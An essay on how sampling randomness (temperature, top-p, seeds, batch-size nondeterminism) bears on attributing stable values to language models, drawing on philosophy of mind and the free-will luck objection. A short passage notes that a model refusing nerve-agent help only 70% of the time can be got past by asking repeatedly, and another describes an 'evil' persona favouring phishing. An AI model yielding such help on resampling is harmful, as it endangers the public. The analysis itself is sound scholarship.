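# Does sampling randomness undermine attributing stable values to language models?

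## How sampling makes a model's answers vary

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. At each step, the model computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and in ordinary use it picks one at random according to those probabilities. As a result, a person who presses "regenerate" often gets a different answer to the same question. This is usually harmless, but it is more puzzling with a moral question, because the second answer may recommend what the first advised against.

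Developers describe their models in terms of values. In *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values the company intends its Claude models to have. They write that Claude's character and values "should remain fundamentally stable" across creative, technical and emotionally difficult conversations, though its tone may change. They also concede that training is imperfect and that Claude's behaviour may fall short. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes the Spec as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency,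 human agency, and care, and quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Neither document guarantees that a model will use the same words twice. The values they describe are supposed to persist across answers, and the question is whether randomness in the answers rules that out.

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether to tell a gravely ill patient the painful truth about her illness when her family wants to hide it from her. The doctor asks for a one-word answer, "tell" or "hide", and sends the same prompt 20 times, each time in a new conversation. The model answers "tell" 14 times and "hide" six times. One observer concludes that the model leans towards honesty. Another replies that the model has no leaning and that the doctor has watched 20 rolls of a loaded die. Knowing where randomness enters the process helps explain their disagreement.

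### From scores to words

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the version that includes temperature:

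$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a number the developer or user sets. The software divides every logit by $T$, raises $e$ to each result, and rescales the resulting values into probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where a similar formula describes how a hot system spreads over more energy states than a cold one.

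Decoding, the procedure that turns the probabilities into text, is the only step with intended randomness. The weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay the same between requests, so on ideal hardware the same prompt would always produce the same scores. The model therefore has a fixed set of probabilities over answers to the doctor's prompt, called its answer distribution, and each of the 20 answers is one draw from it.

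Suppose the choice depends on a single token, and at temperature 1 the model gives "tell" a probability of 0.70 and "hide" 0.30, a ratio of 7 to 3. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares that ratio, which becomes 49 to 9. Doubling the temperature to 2 takes the square root of the original ratio, which becomes about 1.53 to 1.

| Temperature | Probability of "tell" | Expected "tell" answers in 20 draws |
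|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | about 0.84 | about 17 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 14 |
| 2 | about 0.60 | about 12 |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. A very high temperature brings the probability of "tell" close to one half but never below it, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number cannot change their order. Temperature therefore changes how often the most likely token is chosen, but not which token is most likely. A report that the model answers "tell" 70% of the time is incomplete unless it includes the temperature.

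How much temperature matters also depends on how widely the model spreads its probabilities. University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) describes a model suggesting unconventional names for a cat. At temperature 0.2 it offered variations on "Sir Whiskerflame" all three times, and at 1.4 it offered "SpaghettiOs" and "Zorblax". In another example, a model answered a factual question about the origin of a Japanese name at temperatures 0.2, 0.7 and 1.4. The phrasing varied, but the core of the explanation stayed correct.

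Temperature never changes which single token is most likely, but it can change which verdict a model reaches most often in longer answers. Suppose a model starts with one of three opening words. The first has a probability of 0.40 and always leads to "hide", while the other two have 0.30 each and always lead to "tell". At temperature 1, the model reaches "tell" with a probability of 0.60. Below a temperature of about 0.4, "hide" becomes the more common verdict. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely opening, so it always ends at "hide". Because it picks the most likely token at each step, its answer need not be the verdict the model reaches most often. The one-word format in the doctor's example avoids this complication.

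Two other common settings trim the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With a threshold of 0.9, both "tell" and "hide" stay on the list, and their probabilities in the doctor example don't change. With a threshold of 0.6, the probability of "tell" exceeds the threshold by itself, so the model answers "tell" 20 times out of 20, even though the temperature is still 1 and the scores are the same as before.

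The draw is also a calculation. A pseudorandom number generator starts from a number called the seed and computes a long sequence of numbers that look random. The software scales the next number to lie between 0 and 1, then writes "tell" if it is below 0.70 and "hide" otherwise. The same seed with the same probabilities gives the same answer. The doctor could make all 20 answers agree by reusing one seed, but she would learn nothing new about the model. It would still give "tell" a probability of 0.70, even if the seed she reused made all 20 answers "hide".

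### Why answers can still differ at temperature 0

Identical prompts often get different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, because computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1250. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A network sums long lists of numbers, and summing them in a different order can shift its scores slightly.

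Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the change in order between two identical requests mainly to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size depends on traffic, and the low-level routines split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. A model's answer can therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The paper rejects the common explanation that the order changes because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, have many cores that work in parallel and may finish in any order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data on one GPU gives exactly the same result every time, and a model's ordinary computation rarely uses the operations for which finishing order matters.

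To measure the effect, the company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, at temperature 0. They got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers replaced the routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. These fixed-order versions are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with the faster of the two versions they tried.

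Rounding can change a greedy choice only when two tokens are almost tied, as when the Feynman texts diverged over two names for nearly the same place. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny disturbance reverses their order, and the rest of the text follows from the new word. Such a disturbance would not reverse the 0.70 and 0.30 in the doctor's case. The risk is greater for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy. A near-tie over an unimportant word in the first line could therefore change the verdict.

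Atil and colleagues measured how much the effect changes the answers themselves. They ran five models, all now old, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0, top-p 1 and a fixed seed. Accuracy on some tasks differed by up to 15% between the best and worst run. The selected options varied much less than the wording around them. In a task about humorous edits of film and band names, GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any question. In college mathematics, it picked the same option every time for only half the questions. When Atil and colleagues ran the smallest of the models on their own machines, without the usual speed optimisations, its output no longer varied.

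Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a single number for this leftover variation. The background temperature of a system is the temperature at which an ideal, noise-free system would vary as much as the real one does at a nominal 0. They estimate it by comparison:

1. They send each of a set of prompts to the tested model 100 times at temperature 0, and record for each prompt the largest share of identical answers.
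2. They do the same with a small reference model on a stable local machine, 32 times per prompt, at many known temperatures.
3. They look for the known temperature at which the reference model's shares come closest to those of the tested model.

The estimated temperature for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano was 0.05 with one reference model and 0.10 with another, which average to 0.075. The averages for three other models were 0.065 (gemini-2.0-flash), 0.015 (grok-3-mini) and 0 (claude-sonnet-4). These are pilot figures. The last three averages rest on 30 prompts each, and the two estimates for gpt-4.1-nano differ by a factor of two. Answers were also limited to 32 tokens, which would have been too short to show the split in the Feynman texts. If a temperature of 0.075 applied to the doctor's prompt, the formula above would give "hide" about once in 80,000 draws. Hidden noise of this size therefore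 cannot explain six answers in 20, and nearly all of that variation comes from sampling that somebody switched on.

Researchers disagree about whether engineers should remove the remaining noise. Thinking Machines Lab treats it as a fault to repair. Joshi and colleagues object that a single repeatable output per prompt hides the distribution the model computes, so rare but dangerous answers go unnoticed. They would rather ask for answer frequencies that stay stable across repeated runs, or for a meaning that stays stable when the wording changes. They seem right about evaluation, since a doctor who tested the model only at temperature 0 would see "tell" 20 times and never learn that "hide" had a probability of 0.30. But evaluators can still sample many times when the arithmetic is repeatable, so the two positions conflict less than either side suggests.

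### Other sources of variation

Sampling and rounding are only two of the reasons why two answers may differ. The others change the answer distribution itself, sometimes drastically.

| What differs between two requests | Effect on the answer distribution |
|---|---|
| The draw (a new seed) | None |
| Batch size, chip or software, and so the rounding | Usually tiny; it matters near ties |
| Temperature, top-k or top-p | Reshapes it, starting from the same scores |
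| The wording of the question | Produces a new one |
| The context: instructions, earlier messages, stored memories | Produces a new one |
| The model version | Produces a new one, from different weights |

The doctor's 20 answers vary because of the factor in the first row, and perhaps slightly because of the one in the second. If she rephrased the question, or mentioned first that the patient had always been anxious, the probability of "tell" might move from 0.70 to 0.95 or to 0.20, and chance would not explain the shift. A model can show either kind of variation without the other. At temperature 0, a model may give the same answer every time it sees a prompt, yet reverse its advice when "hide it from her" becomes "protect her from it". Joshi and colleagues report a similar pattern in tests of instruction-following, where models that looked perfectly reliable on the standard prompts often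 failed on paraphrased or reordered ones. Another model might answer "tell" about 14 times in 20 however anyone phrases the question. Anthropic's hope for stability across different conversations is much more about wording and context than about the random draw.

A version change is the hardest of these to notice from outside, because providers can replace the model behind a name without announcing it. OpenAI lets developers set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" that helps them spot changes in its systems, but it promises only "mostly consistent" output. Ten answers collected in spring and ten in autumn under the same product name may come from two different models.

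## What it means to say that a model holds a value

The two observers of the doctor's experiment agree that there were 14 answers of "tell" and six of "hide", but disagree about whether this amounts to valuing honesty. A stable value, in the usual sense, is a lasting tendency to favour some considerations over others that shows across repeated answers, different wordings and different situations. Philosophers of mind have competing accounts of what it takes to have such a tendency. They developed these accounts for beliefs and desires, but the accounts extend easily to values, since someone who values honesty at least wants people to know the truth. Randomness is a much greater threat to some versions of the claim that a model holds a value than to others.

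### Values as dispositions

Dispositionalists hold that to want something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's formula, on which, roughly, a person desires an outcome if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about, supposing her beliefs were true. By extension, a model values honesty if it is disposed to choose and recommend whatever lets people know the truth. The formula does not specify how often the model must do so.

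A disposition need not show every time. A fragile wine glass sometimes survives a fall, and the weight in a loaded die makes six more likely on every throw, even when the die lands on two. The observer who compared the model to a loaded die has therefore conceded that it has a lasting tendency, which is part of the case for saying that it holds a value. The doctor's model has such a tendency, since it gave "tell" a probability of 0.70 before every draw, including the six that came out as "hide".

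Unlike the die, a model that holds a value should respond to reasons, so its probabilities should change when the relevant facts do. The probability of "tell" should rise if the patient has asked to hear everything and fall if she has said she would rather not know. If it stayed at 0.70 through all such changes, or if "hide" took the lead whenever the doctor listed it first, the model would be favouring a word or a position on the page rather than honesty. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) bases a test on this idea: a model that genuinely prefers A to B should, except in unusual cases, still prefer A when A has more of what makes it attractive. A single 70/30 split shows that the model has a tendency, but not what it tends towards.

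Some dispositionalists require more than behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel, whose view Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, includes conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief. He considers a being with only some of the usual dispositions a borderline believer. On a similar view of values, a model that recommends honesty but feels nothing about lying would be at most a borderline case of valuing honesty, even if it answered "tell" every time.

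### Is a tendency that fails 30% of the time too weak?

A sceptic may accept that dispositions can be probabilistic but object that one that fails three times in ten is too weak to count as a value. Few people would say that a man values punctuality if he is late for three meetings in ten.

With any fixed cut-off, whether a model holds a value can depend on the temperature. Suppose the cut-off is a rate of at least 80%. The doctor's model falls short at temperature 1, with 70%, but qualifies at 0.5, with about 84%. Lowering the temperature would therefore give the model a value without changing its weights. The sceptic can answer that people should judge the product as they use it, at the temperature its developer chose. That is reasonable, but the claim is then about the weights and settings together, and must specify both.

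The objection also counts every "hide" as a failure of honesty. In the doctor's question, honesty competes with compassion and with the family's wishes, and thoughtful doctors disagree about such cases. An adviser who cares a good deal about honesty might still choose "hide" in a close case. But the sceptic has a point, because a human adviser who says "tell" on Monday and "hide" on Friday can usually name something that changed in between. The doctor sent the same words 20 times, and the one-word answers contained no written reasoning that could have differed. The model may weigh honesty against compassion, but that weighing produced the 0.70, and only the random number determined which answer came out.

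The sceptic is right about values that are supposed to work as limits. Suppose a model refuses 70% of requests to help make a nerve agent. Anyone it refuses can ask again, and if the draws are independent, someone who asks ten times has about a 97% chance of getting help at least once. It would be misleading to say that such a model values not helping with chemical weapons. A model can depart from a value 30% of the time and still hold it if the value is a consideration it weighs against others in hard cases, but not if the value is a rule it should never break.

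### Values as the best prediction

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett approach beliefs and desires from the standpoint of someone trying to make sense of a system's behaviour. In a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman say that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well (quoted in Smolin and Wilder, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026). On this definition, an interpreter does not need to look inside the system.

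An observer who always predicts "tell" will be right about 14 of the 20 answers in the doctor example, while one who guesses at random will be right about ten on average. But an observer could predict these answers just as well from the fact that the prompt gets "tell" 70% of the time, without mentioning honesty. Attributing a value to the model becomes useful when it helps predict answers to other questions. If the model values honesty, it should also lean towards telling a buyer about a fault in a used car, or an employer about an error in the accounts. Smolin and Wilder run a test of this general kind for beliefs, using some of a model's answers to predict the rest.

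"Sufficiently well" has no numerical threshold, so interpretationists compare an attribution with its rivals. An attribution that correctly predicts 70% of answers across 100 varied dilemmas is respectable if nothing simpler does better, but unimpressive if the rule "the model picks whichever option comes first" predicts 75%. Interpretationists also have to decide whether they want to predict single answers or frequencies, because sampling limits the accuracy of single-answer predictions but hardly limits predictions of frequencies. If the probability of the honest answer were 0.70 in every dilemma, even an observer who understood the model perfectly could not expect to get more than 70% of single answers right. The same observer could predict how many of 1,000 answers would be honest, usually to within about 30.

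Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if an observer can interpret its behaviour as coming from that desire, whether or not the system has a mind in any deeper sense. The question about randomness still applies under this weaker definition, because a model's behaviour could be too erratic for an observer to attribute even a quasi-value to it.

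### Values as internal states

Representationalists hold that a system must have a certain kind of internal state to hold a value. On Jerry Fodor's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set out, a belief or desire is an internal state that has a content, causes behaviour and largely follows the generalisations of everyday psychology. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions for a state to count as a belief: it should generally be true, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across different topics and guide what the system does. Values have no obvious counterpart to truth, but the other three conditions apply to values too.

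For a representationalist, the 70/30 split alone is almost no evidence for or against the model valuing honesty. On ideal hardware, the network does exactly the same computation before each of the 20 draws, so the same internal state precedes both "tell" and "hide". A researcher would have to find a candidate state, weaken it and measure the probability of "tell". If the probability dropped from 0.70 to 0.40, the state had been making honesty more likely, and if it stayed the same, the state had no effect on the answer. On this account, a model can hold a value however much its answers vary, provided that the state is present and consistently favours the same answer. Even 20 identical answers would not establish a value if they came from a memorised phrase. Longer answers complicate the analysis, because the internal states diverge along with the text.

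Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that beliefs and desires require both internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but leave open whether models have the dispositions. They say the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. If they are right, evidence of a suitable internal state could not settle whether a model holds a value without evidence about its outputs.

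Researchers have found at least one internal state that looks like a preference. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who identified a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model likes a task. When the model was its usual helpful self, activity along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an "evil" character, the activity was strong for phishing. Because the apparent preference changed with the character the model was playing, it is hard to say whose preference it was.

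### What holds the value

The bearer of a value is whatever has the disposition or the internal state. The bearer is obvious for people, but there are several candidates for a language model.

Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the trained weights as the holder of values, though they are the natural first candidate because they are what the developer trains and releases. The model, understood as its weights, is an abstract mathematical function that does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may run on servers in several locations and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

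Chalmers settles on what he calls a thread, which is tied to a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin favour a slightly different candidate, the virtual instance, which is one model running in one conversation. If a provider switches models halfway through a conversation, the thread continues but the virtual instance ends. Beckmann and Butlin base their argument on the intermediate results that a model stores for every token it processes and draws on when it writes the next one. Those results can include plans. When Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", it had an internal feature for "rabbit" active before it wrote the first word of the line. A different model cannot use these stored results. It has to reread the transcript and build its own, and it might well plan a different rhyme.

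The remaining candidates are characters. By a persona, Beckmann and Butlin mean a stable profile of dispositions that one can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. The helpful assistant is the main example. They distinguish two ways in which a persona might be a bearer:

- An instance-persona is the part of one conversation in which a given persona is active, so a conversation that changes character has two bearers in succession.
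- A model-persona is the machinery in the model that works whenever that persona is active, so the same assistant speaks in millions of conversations.

They leave the choice open between these two and the virtual instance. The model-persona is an attractive choice for claims about values because when Anthropic writes that Claude's values should stay the same across conversations, "Claude" must refer to something that exists in more than one conversation.

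### Many characters at once

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) doubt that a model ever settles on one character. They describe a model together with its sampling procedure as a simulator that can play an endless range of characters. At any point in a conversation, it maintains a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, which they call a superposition. Further text narrows the distribution. They hold that the simulator itself has no beliefs, preferences or goals.

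They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human who plays fairly chooses the object at the start, but a chatbot told to "think of an object" does not commit to one. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of possible objects. Suppose the guesser has learned that the object is metal, smaller than a shoe and common in kitchens. She gives up, and the chatbot says the object was a spoon. When she presses "regenerate", it says the object was a whisk, which fits all the answers equally well. If the chatbot had chosen a spoon at the start, the second reveal would be inexplicable. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game, designed to show students that no object has been chosen at the beginning.

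If values work the same way, "tell" does not report a value the model already held, just as "spoon" does not report an object it already had in mind. Ajayi and colleagues describe a dispute between this view and that of Mazeika and colleagues, who argue that stable values emerge in models as they grow larger.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. Little favours a spoon over a whisk, whereas nearly all the characters in the distribution may share certain values. If almost every character that fits a medical conversation cares about honesty, the model will show honesty consistently across samples without having picked any one character. Regenerating the answer also tests only whether the model has strictly committed to one object. A chatbot that named the spoon in 19 of 20 reveals would fail this test, even though it clearly had a strong tendency to choose spoons.

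Models have also changed since 2023. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. According to Marks and colleagues, whose theory Beckmann and Butlin adopt, later training keeps the repertoire of characters but concentrates probability on the helpful assistant. Shanahan and colleagues also mention in a footnote that a chatbot could fix its object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Reasoning models now routinely write such monologues. One that wrote "spoon" there could stick to it for the rest of the game, but the commitment would be recorded in that conversation and not in the weights, so a new game from the same starting point could still produce a whisk.

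### How one scatter can be stable and unstable

Because the doctor started a new conversation each time, the number of bearers behind her 20 answers depends on which candidate is right.

| Bearer | Number behind the 20 answers | What the 14–6 split is |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One | Varying answers from one fixed tendency |
| The assistant as a model-persona | One, if the same persona was active each time | A single character's uneven advice |
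| One conversation | Twenty | A disagreement among 20 bearers that answered once each |

If values belong to individual conversations, a 14-to-six split among 20 of them is not evidence of instability. Each conversation may be consistent throughout, just as 20 doctors can split 14 to six without any of them changing their mind.

The opposite pattern is also possible. Suppose that in every conversation the model begins by advising "tell" and comes round to "hide" after 40 messages of pleading from the family. Each conversation is then unstable as a bearer of the value, but the weights respond to the same pressure in the same way every time. Beckmann and Butlin report a real case of drift. They took a conversation that gradually leads the open model Qwen 3 32B to speak as a conscious being, then asked it "who are you?" ten times. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they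 edited its stored activity from earlier turns back towards the assistant, it called itself a "language model" every time. Anyone who checked only whether repeated draws agreed would have found perfect stability in both conditions and missed the change of character.

The same scatter in one-word answers can also come from two different situations. A single character might be torn, choosing openness with a probability of 0.70 on each question. Or a frank character might appear in 70% of conversations and a protective one in 30%, both with firm views. A second, similar question in the same conversation might distinguish these situations. If the torn character's choices were independent, it would choose openness both times in 49% of conversations, secrecy both times in 9%, and one of each in 42%. The firm characters would never give a mixed pair. However, the first answer is part of the model's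 input when it generates the second, and the model may simply stay consistent with it, as in twenty questions. A matching pair could therefore result from the first random draw rather than from a view the character already held.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much of the variation in models' stated beliefs is associated with the course of the conversation. They had two models reason about cases such as whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. For each case, they sampled several lines of reasoning and drew several probability estimates from each line. About half of the variation in estimates for the same case was between lines of reasoning, and the other half was among estimates that shared the same reasoning. Answers from one line still helped predict answers from another, so the conversations also had tendencies in common. Values may behave differently from beliefs,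 but the result suggests that the choice between attributing values to the weights and attributing them to individual conversations is partly a matter of degree.

### What a claim must specify

"This model values honesty" is too vague to test. A usable claim has to specify five things, illustrated here with the doctor's model.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Bearer | The assistant character, in any conversation with this version of the model |
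| Value | Giving patients the truth about their condition, in preference to shielding them from distress |
| Range of situations | Questions from doctors about adult patients who have not asked to be kept in the dark, in several wordings |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, with no top-k or top-p limit |
| Tolerated rate of departure | At most 20% of answers |

The tolerated rate needs the most care. Whoever makes the claim should choose it before seeing the answers and for a reason, such as how much harm a wrong answer would do. They should also say what counts as a departure. If the patient has begged not to know, "hide" may be what a person who values honesty would advise, and such cases belong outside the stated range. Finally, they should say whether the limit applies to each wording or only to the average across wordings. A model that departs in 10% of its answers to each of ten wordings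 has the same average as one that always departs on one wording and never on the other nine, but only the second model has a wording that reliably makes it depart.

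## The luck objection in the debate over free will

The idea that chance and character exclude each other comes from an old dispute about free will. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Compatibilists hold that people could act freely in such a world. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) hold that they could not, but that people do act freely. They conclude that at least some choices are undetermined, meaning that more than one choice is really possible until the person chooses.

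According to the luck objection, this openness makes things worse. If nothing before the choice fixed which way it would go, it seems to be luck that it went one way rather than the other, and nobody controls luck. Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, takes a two-line version from the philosopher Christopher Franklin:

1. An undetermined action is a matter of luck.
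2. An action that is a matter of luck is not free.

Libertarians say that free actions have to be undetermined, so if both claims are true, nobody could act freely in their sense. Much depends on what "luck" means, and versions of the objection differ mainly on that point.

### Hume and Hobart on acts without a source

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that liberty, understood as the absence of necessity, would be the same thing as chance. He thought that a cause necessitates its effect, so an act that nothing necessitates would have no cause, not even the agent.

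Hobart (1934), in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, developed this into an argument about praise and blame. When a man reproaches himself with "How selfish of me!", he attributes a bad quality to himself and regrets that it produced the act. Hobart defines character as "the sum of a man's tendencies to action, considered in their relative strength". To praise someone as courageous for an act is to say that the act came from those tendencies. If it arose independently of everything she wanted and cared about, we learn nothing about her from it, and she deserves no credit. Hobart compares such an act to a decision put into her mind by "a freakish demon", or to her legs suddenly carrying her somewhere she did not want to go.

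Some libertarians answer that an inner self stands above the motives and picks between them. Hobart compares them to villagers who listened to their pastor explain how a locomotive works, accepted every step, and then asked whether there was a horse inside. But the inner self must also decide somehow. Either it follows its own preferences, which is what Hobart means by determination, or nothing determines its decision.

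Hobart argues that pure chance in what people do takes away their freedom to the extent that it occurs. He does not claim that determinism is true, and he allows that there may be small swerves of this kind.

The usual reply is that an undetermined event can still have a cause, as Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1971. Radiation, for example, can cause a cancer without making it inevitable. Similarly, a woman's honesty can cause her to own up to a mistake even if there was some chance she would keep quiet. Franklin thinks this defeats the Hume–Hobart version, and he seems right. It even fits Hobart's definition of character, since a tendency can have a certain strength without guaranteeing an action. But the woman's fear inclined her to keep quiet, and the reply does not explain why she owned up instead.

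### The rollback argument

Peter van Inwagen built an argument on this gap in 2000. A woman called Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. She thinks seriously about both and tells the truth. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that her choice was free and therefore undetermined.
2. God returns the universe to exactly the state it was in just before she chose, and lets events run on. Alice has the same memories, reasons and thoughts as before. God does this again and again.
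3. Since nothing determines her choice, she lies in some replays and tells the truth in others.
4. As the replays add up, the proportion of lies settles near some value. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, gives the example of 35 lies after 100 replays, 326 after 1,000 and 3,076 after 10,000, which suggests a value of about 0.3.
5. The best explanation is that lying had that probability every time, including the first.
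6. Her original choice was therefore like the toss of a weighted coin. Nobody can determine how such a toss comes out, so she did not choose freely.

In van Inwagen's simplest case, the outcomes are split about evenly after 726 replays of the same choice. He thinks anyone watching would have to conclude that the 727th will be a matter of chance. The replays are meant to show that the original choice was already a matter of chance.

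A second example is meant to explain why chance removes an ability. A candidate for public office asks a friend to promise not to reveal a damaging secret. The friend knows there is a 0.43 probability that he will reveal it, so he seems to be in no position to promise. Van Inwagen suggests that this is because he is not *able* to keep silent, although he may well do so. Franklin objects that the friend's situation is peculiar, because nothing he does now can change the odds. An ordinary person can firmly resolve to say nothing, which may make silence much more likely or even certain.

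Van Inwagen is convinced that people have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism. Since he cannot find the mistake in the argument, he calls free will a mystery.

Laura Ekstrom thinks the luck objection rests on an ambiguity in the word "chance". If a chance event is one with a probability below 1, undetermined acts are chance events, but they are not obviously unfree. If it is one that happens without purpose, chance acts are plausibly unfree, but undetermined acts need not be chance acts, since Alice had reasons for what she did. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, therefore restates the argument without the words "chance" and "luck". In his example, Clara turns the key of a machine that lights a red or a white lamp, each with a probability of one half. She controls whether a lamp lights, but not which one. Shabo then supposes that her decision to turn the key also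 had a probability of one half, and asks what makes that decision up to her when the colour of the lamp was not.

Clara's decision is an action, unlike the lighting of the lamp. Shabo grants this but does not think it is enough. He imagines an implant that sometimes scrambles the signals in Clara's brain just before she decides, so that each choice becomes equally likely. In the runs where the implant fails to activate, her deliberation happens to leave the same even odds. A libertarian has to explain what gives Clara a power over the outcome in those runs that the machine's operator lacks over the lamp. This version of the argument is better because it only needs to show that nobody can point to the relevant difference, not that probability and freedom can never go together.

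### Do the replays have to settle?

Buchak rejects step 4. Van Inwagen expects the proportion of lies to settle because of the law of large numbers, the theorem that the share of heads approaches a coin's probability of landing heads over many tosses. But the theorem applies only to events that have a fixed probability, and the argument is supposed to establish that Alice's choice has one.

Buchak describes a series of replays in which the share of lies never settles. Alice lies in the first replay, tells the truth in the next nine, lies in the next 90, tells the truth in the next 900, and so on. At the ends of these blocks, the overall share of lies alternates between about 1/11 and 10/11. Nothing in van Inwagen's story makes such a series impossible or even unlikely. A libertarian can therefore accept that an act with a definite prior chance is unfree, but hold that free acts have no such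 chance. Buchak argues that physics may leave room for this. Drawing on Alan Hájek, she points out that quantum mechanics gives the probability of a result *given* that someone takes a measurement, but arguably gives no probability for the person's decision to take it.

Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, accepts Buchak's criticism of step 4 but thinks libertarians need the probabilities anyway. They want free agents to be rational, so an agent's reasons should tend to influence her according to how strong she takes them to be. If Alice sees much better reasons for honesty than for lying, those reasons should make her more likely to tell the truth. They can do this only if telling the truth already has some likelihood for them to raise. That likelihood can be vague, such as "about 0.8" or "much higher than that of lying", but an outcome with vague odds seems no more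 under her control than one with exact odds.

Schlosser's answer is persuasive. Alice's reasons are the same in every replay, so it would be strange if they led her to lie in 90 replays and then tell the truth in the next 900. The rollback argument would not apply to a choice that had no probability at all, but such a choice would be much more like the work of Hobart's demon.

Pruss (2022) questions whether settled frequencies count against control. The replays could all come out the same, settle at some intermediate proportion, or never settle. Pruss holds that the uniform result would count against Alice's control, and that the unsettled one would either count against it or be neutral. Not every possible result can count against the same thing, so a settled proportion must be neutral or count in favour of control. Compatibilists will not accept that a uniform result counts against control,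 since someone who told the truth in all of a thousand replays would look to Hobart like a model of self-control. Even for libertarians, Pruss's reply works only if the frequencies are evidence, whereas Shabo's question about Clara's decision arises from the even odds alone.

### Present luck

Alfred Mele raises a similar difficulty without using replays. Widerker and Schnall (2015), in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, retell his story of Diana, a goddess who wants to create free and rational people. She is a libertarian, so she designs them to be able to decide against their own best judgement. One of them, Joe, judges that a certain action would be best and decides to do it. In another possible world with the same laws and exactly the same past up to that moment, Joe makes the opposite decision. Diana worries that this difference is a matter of luck, because nothing about Joe's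 character, reasoning or effort explains it.

Mele calls this *present* luck because it enters at the moment of choice. It is distinct from luck in a person's upbringing and luck in how an act turns out, as when one of two equally careless drivers happens to hit a child.

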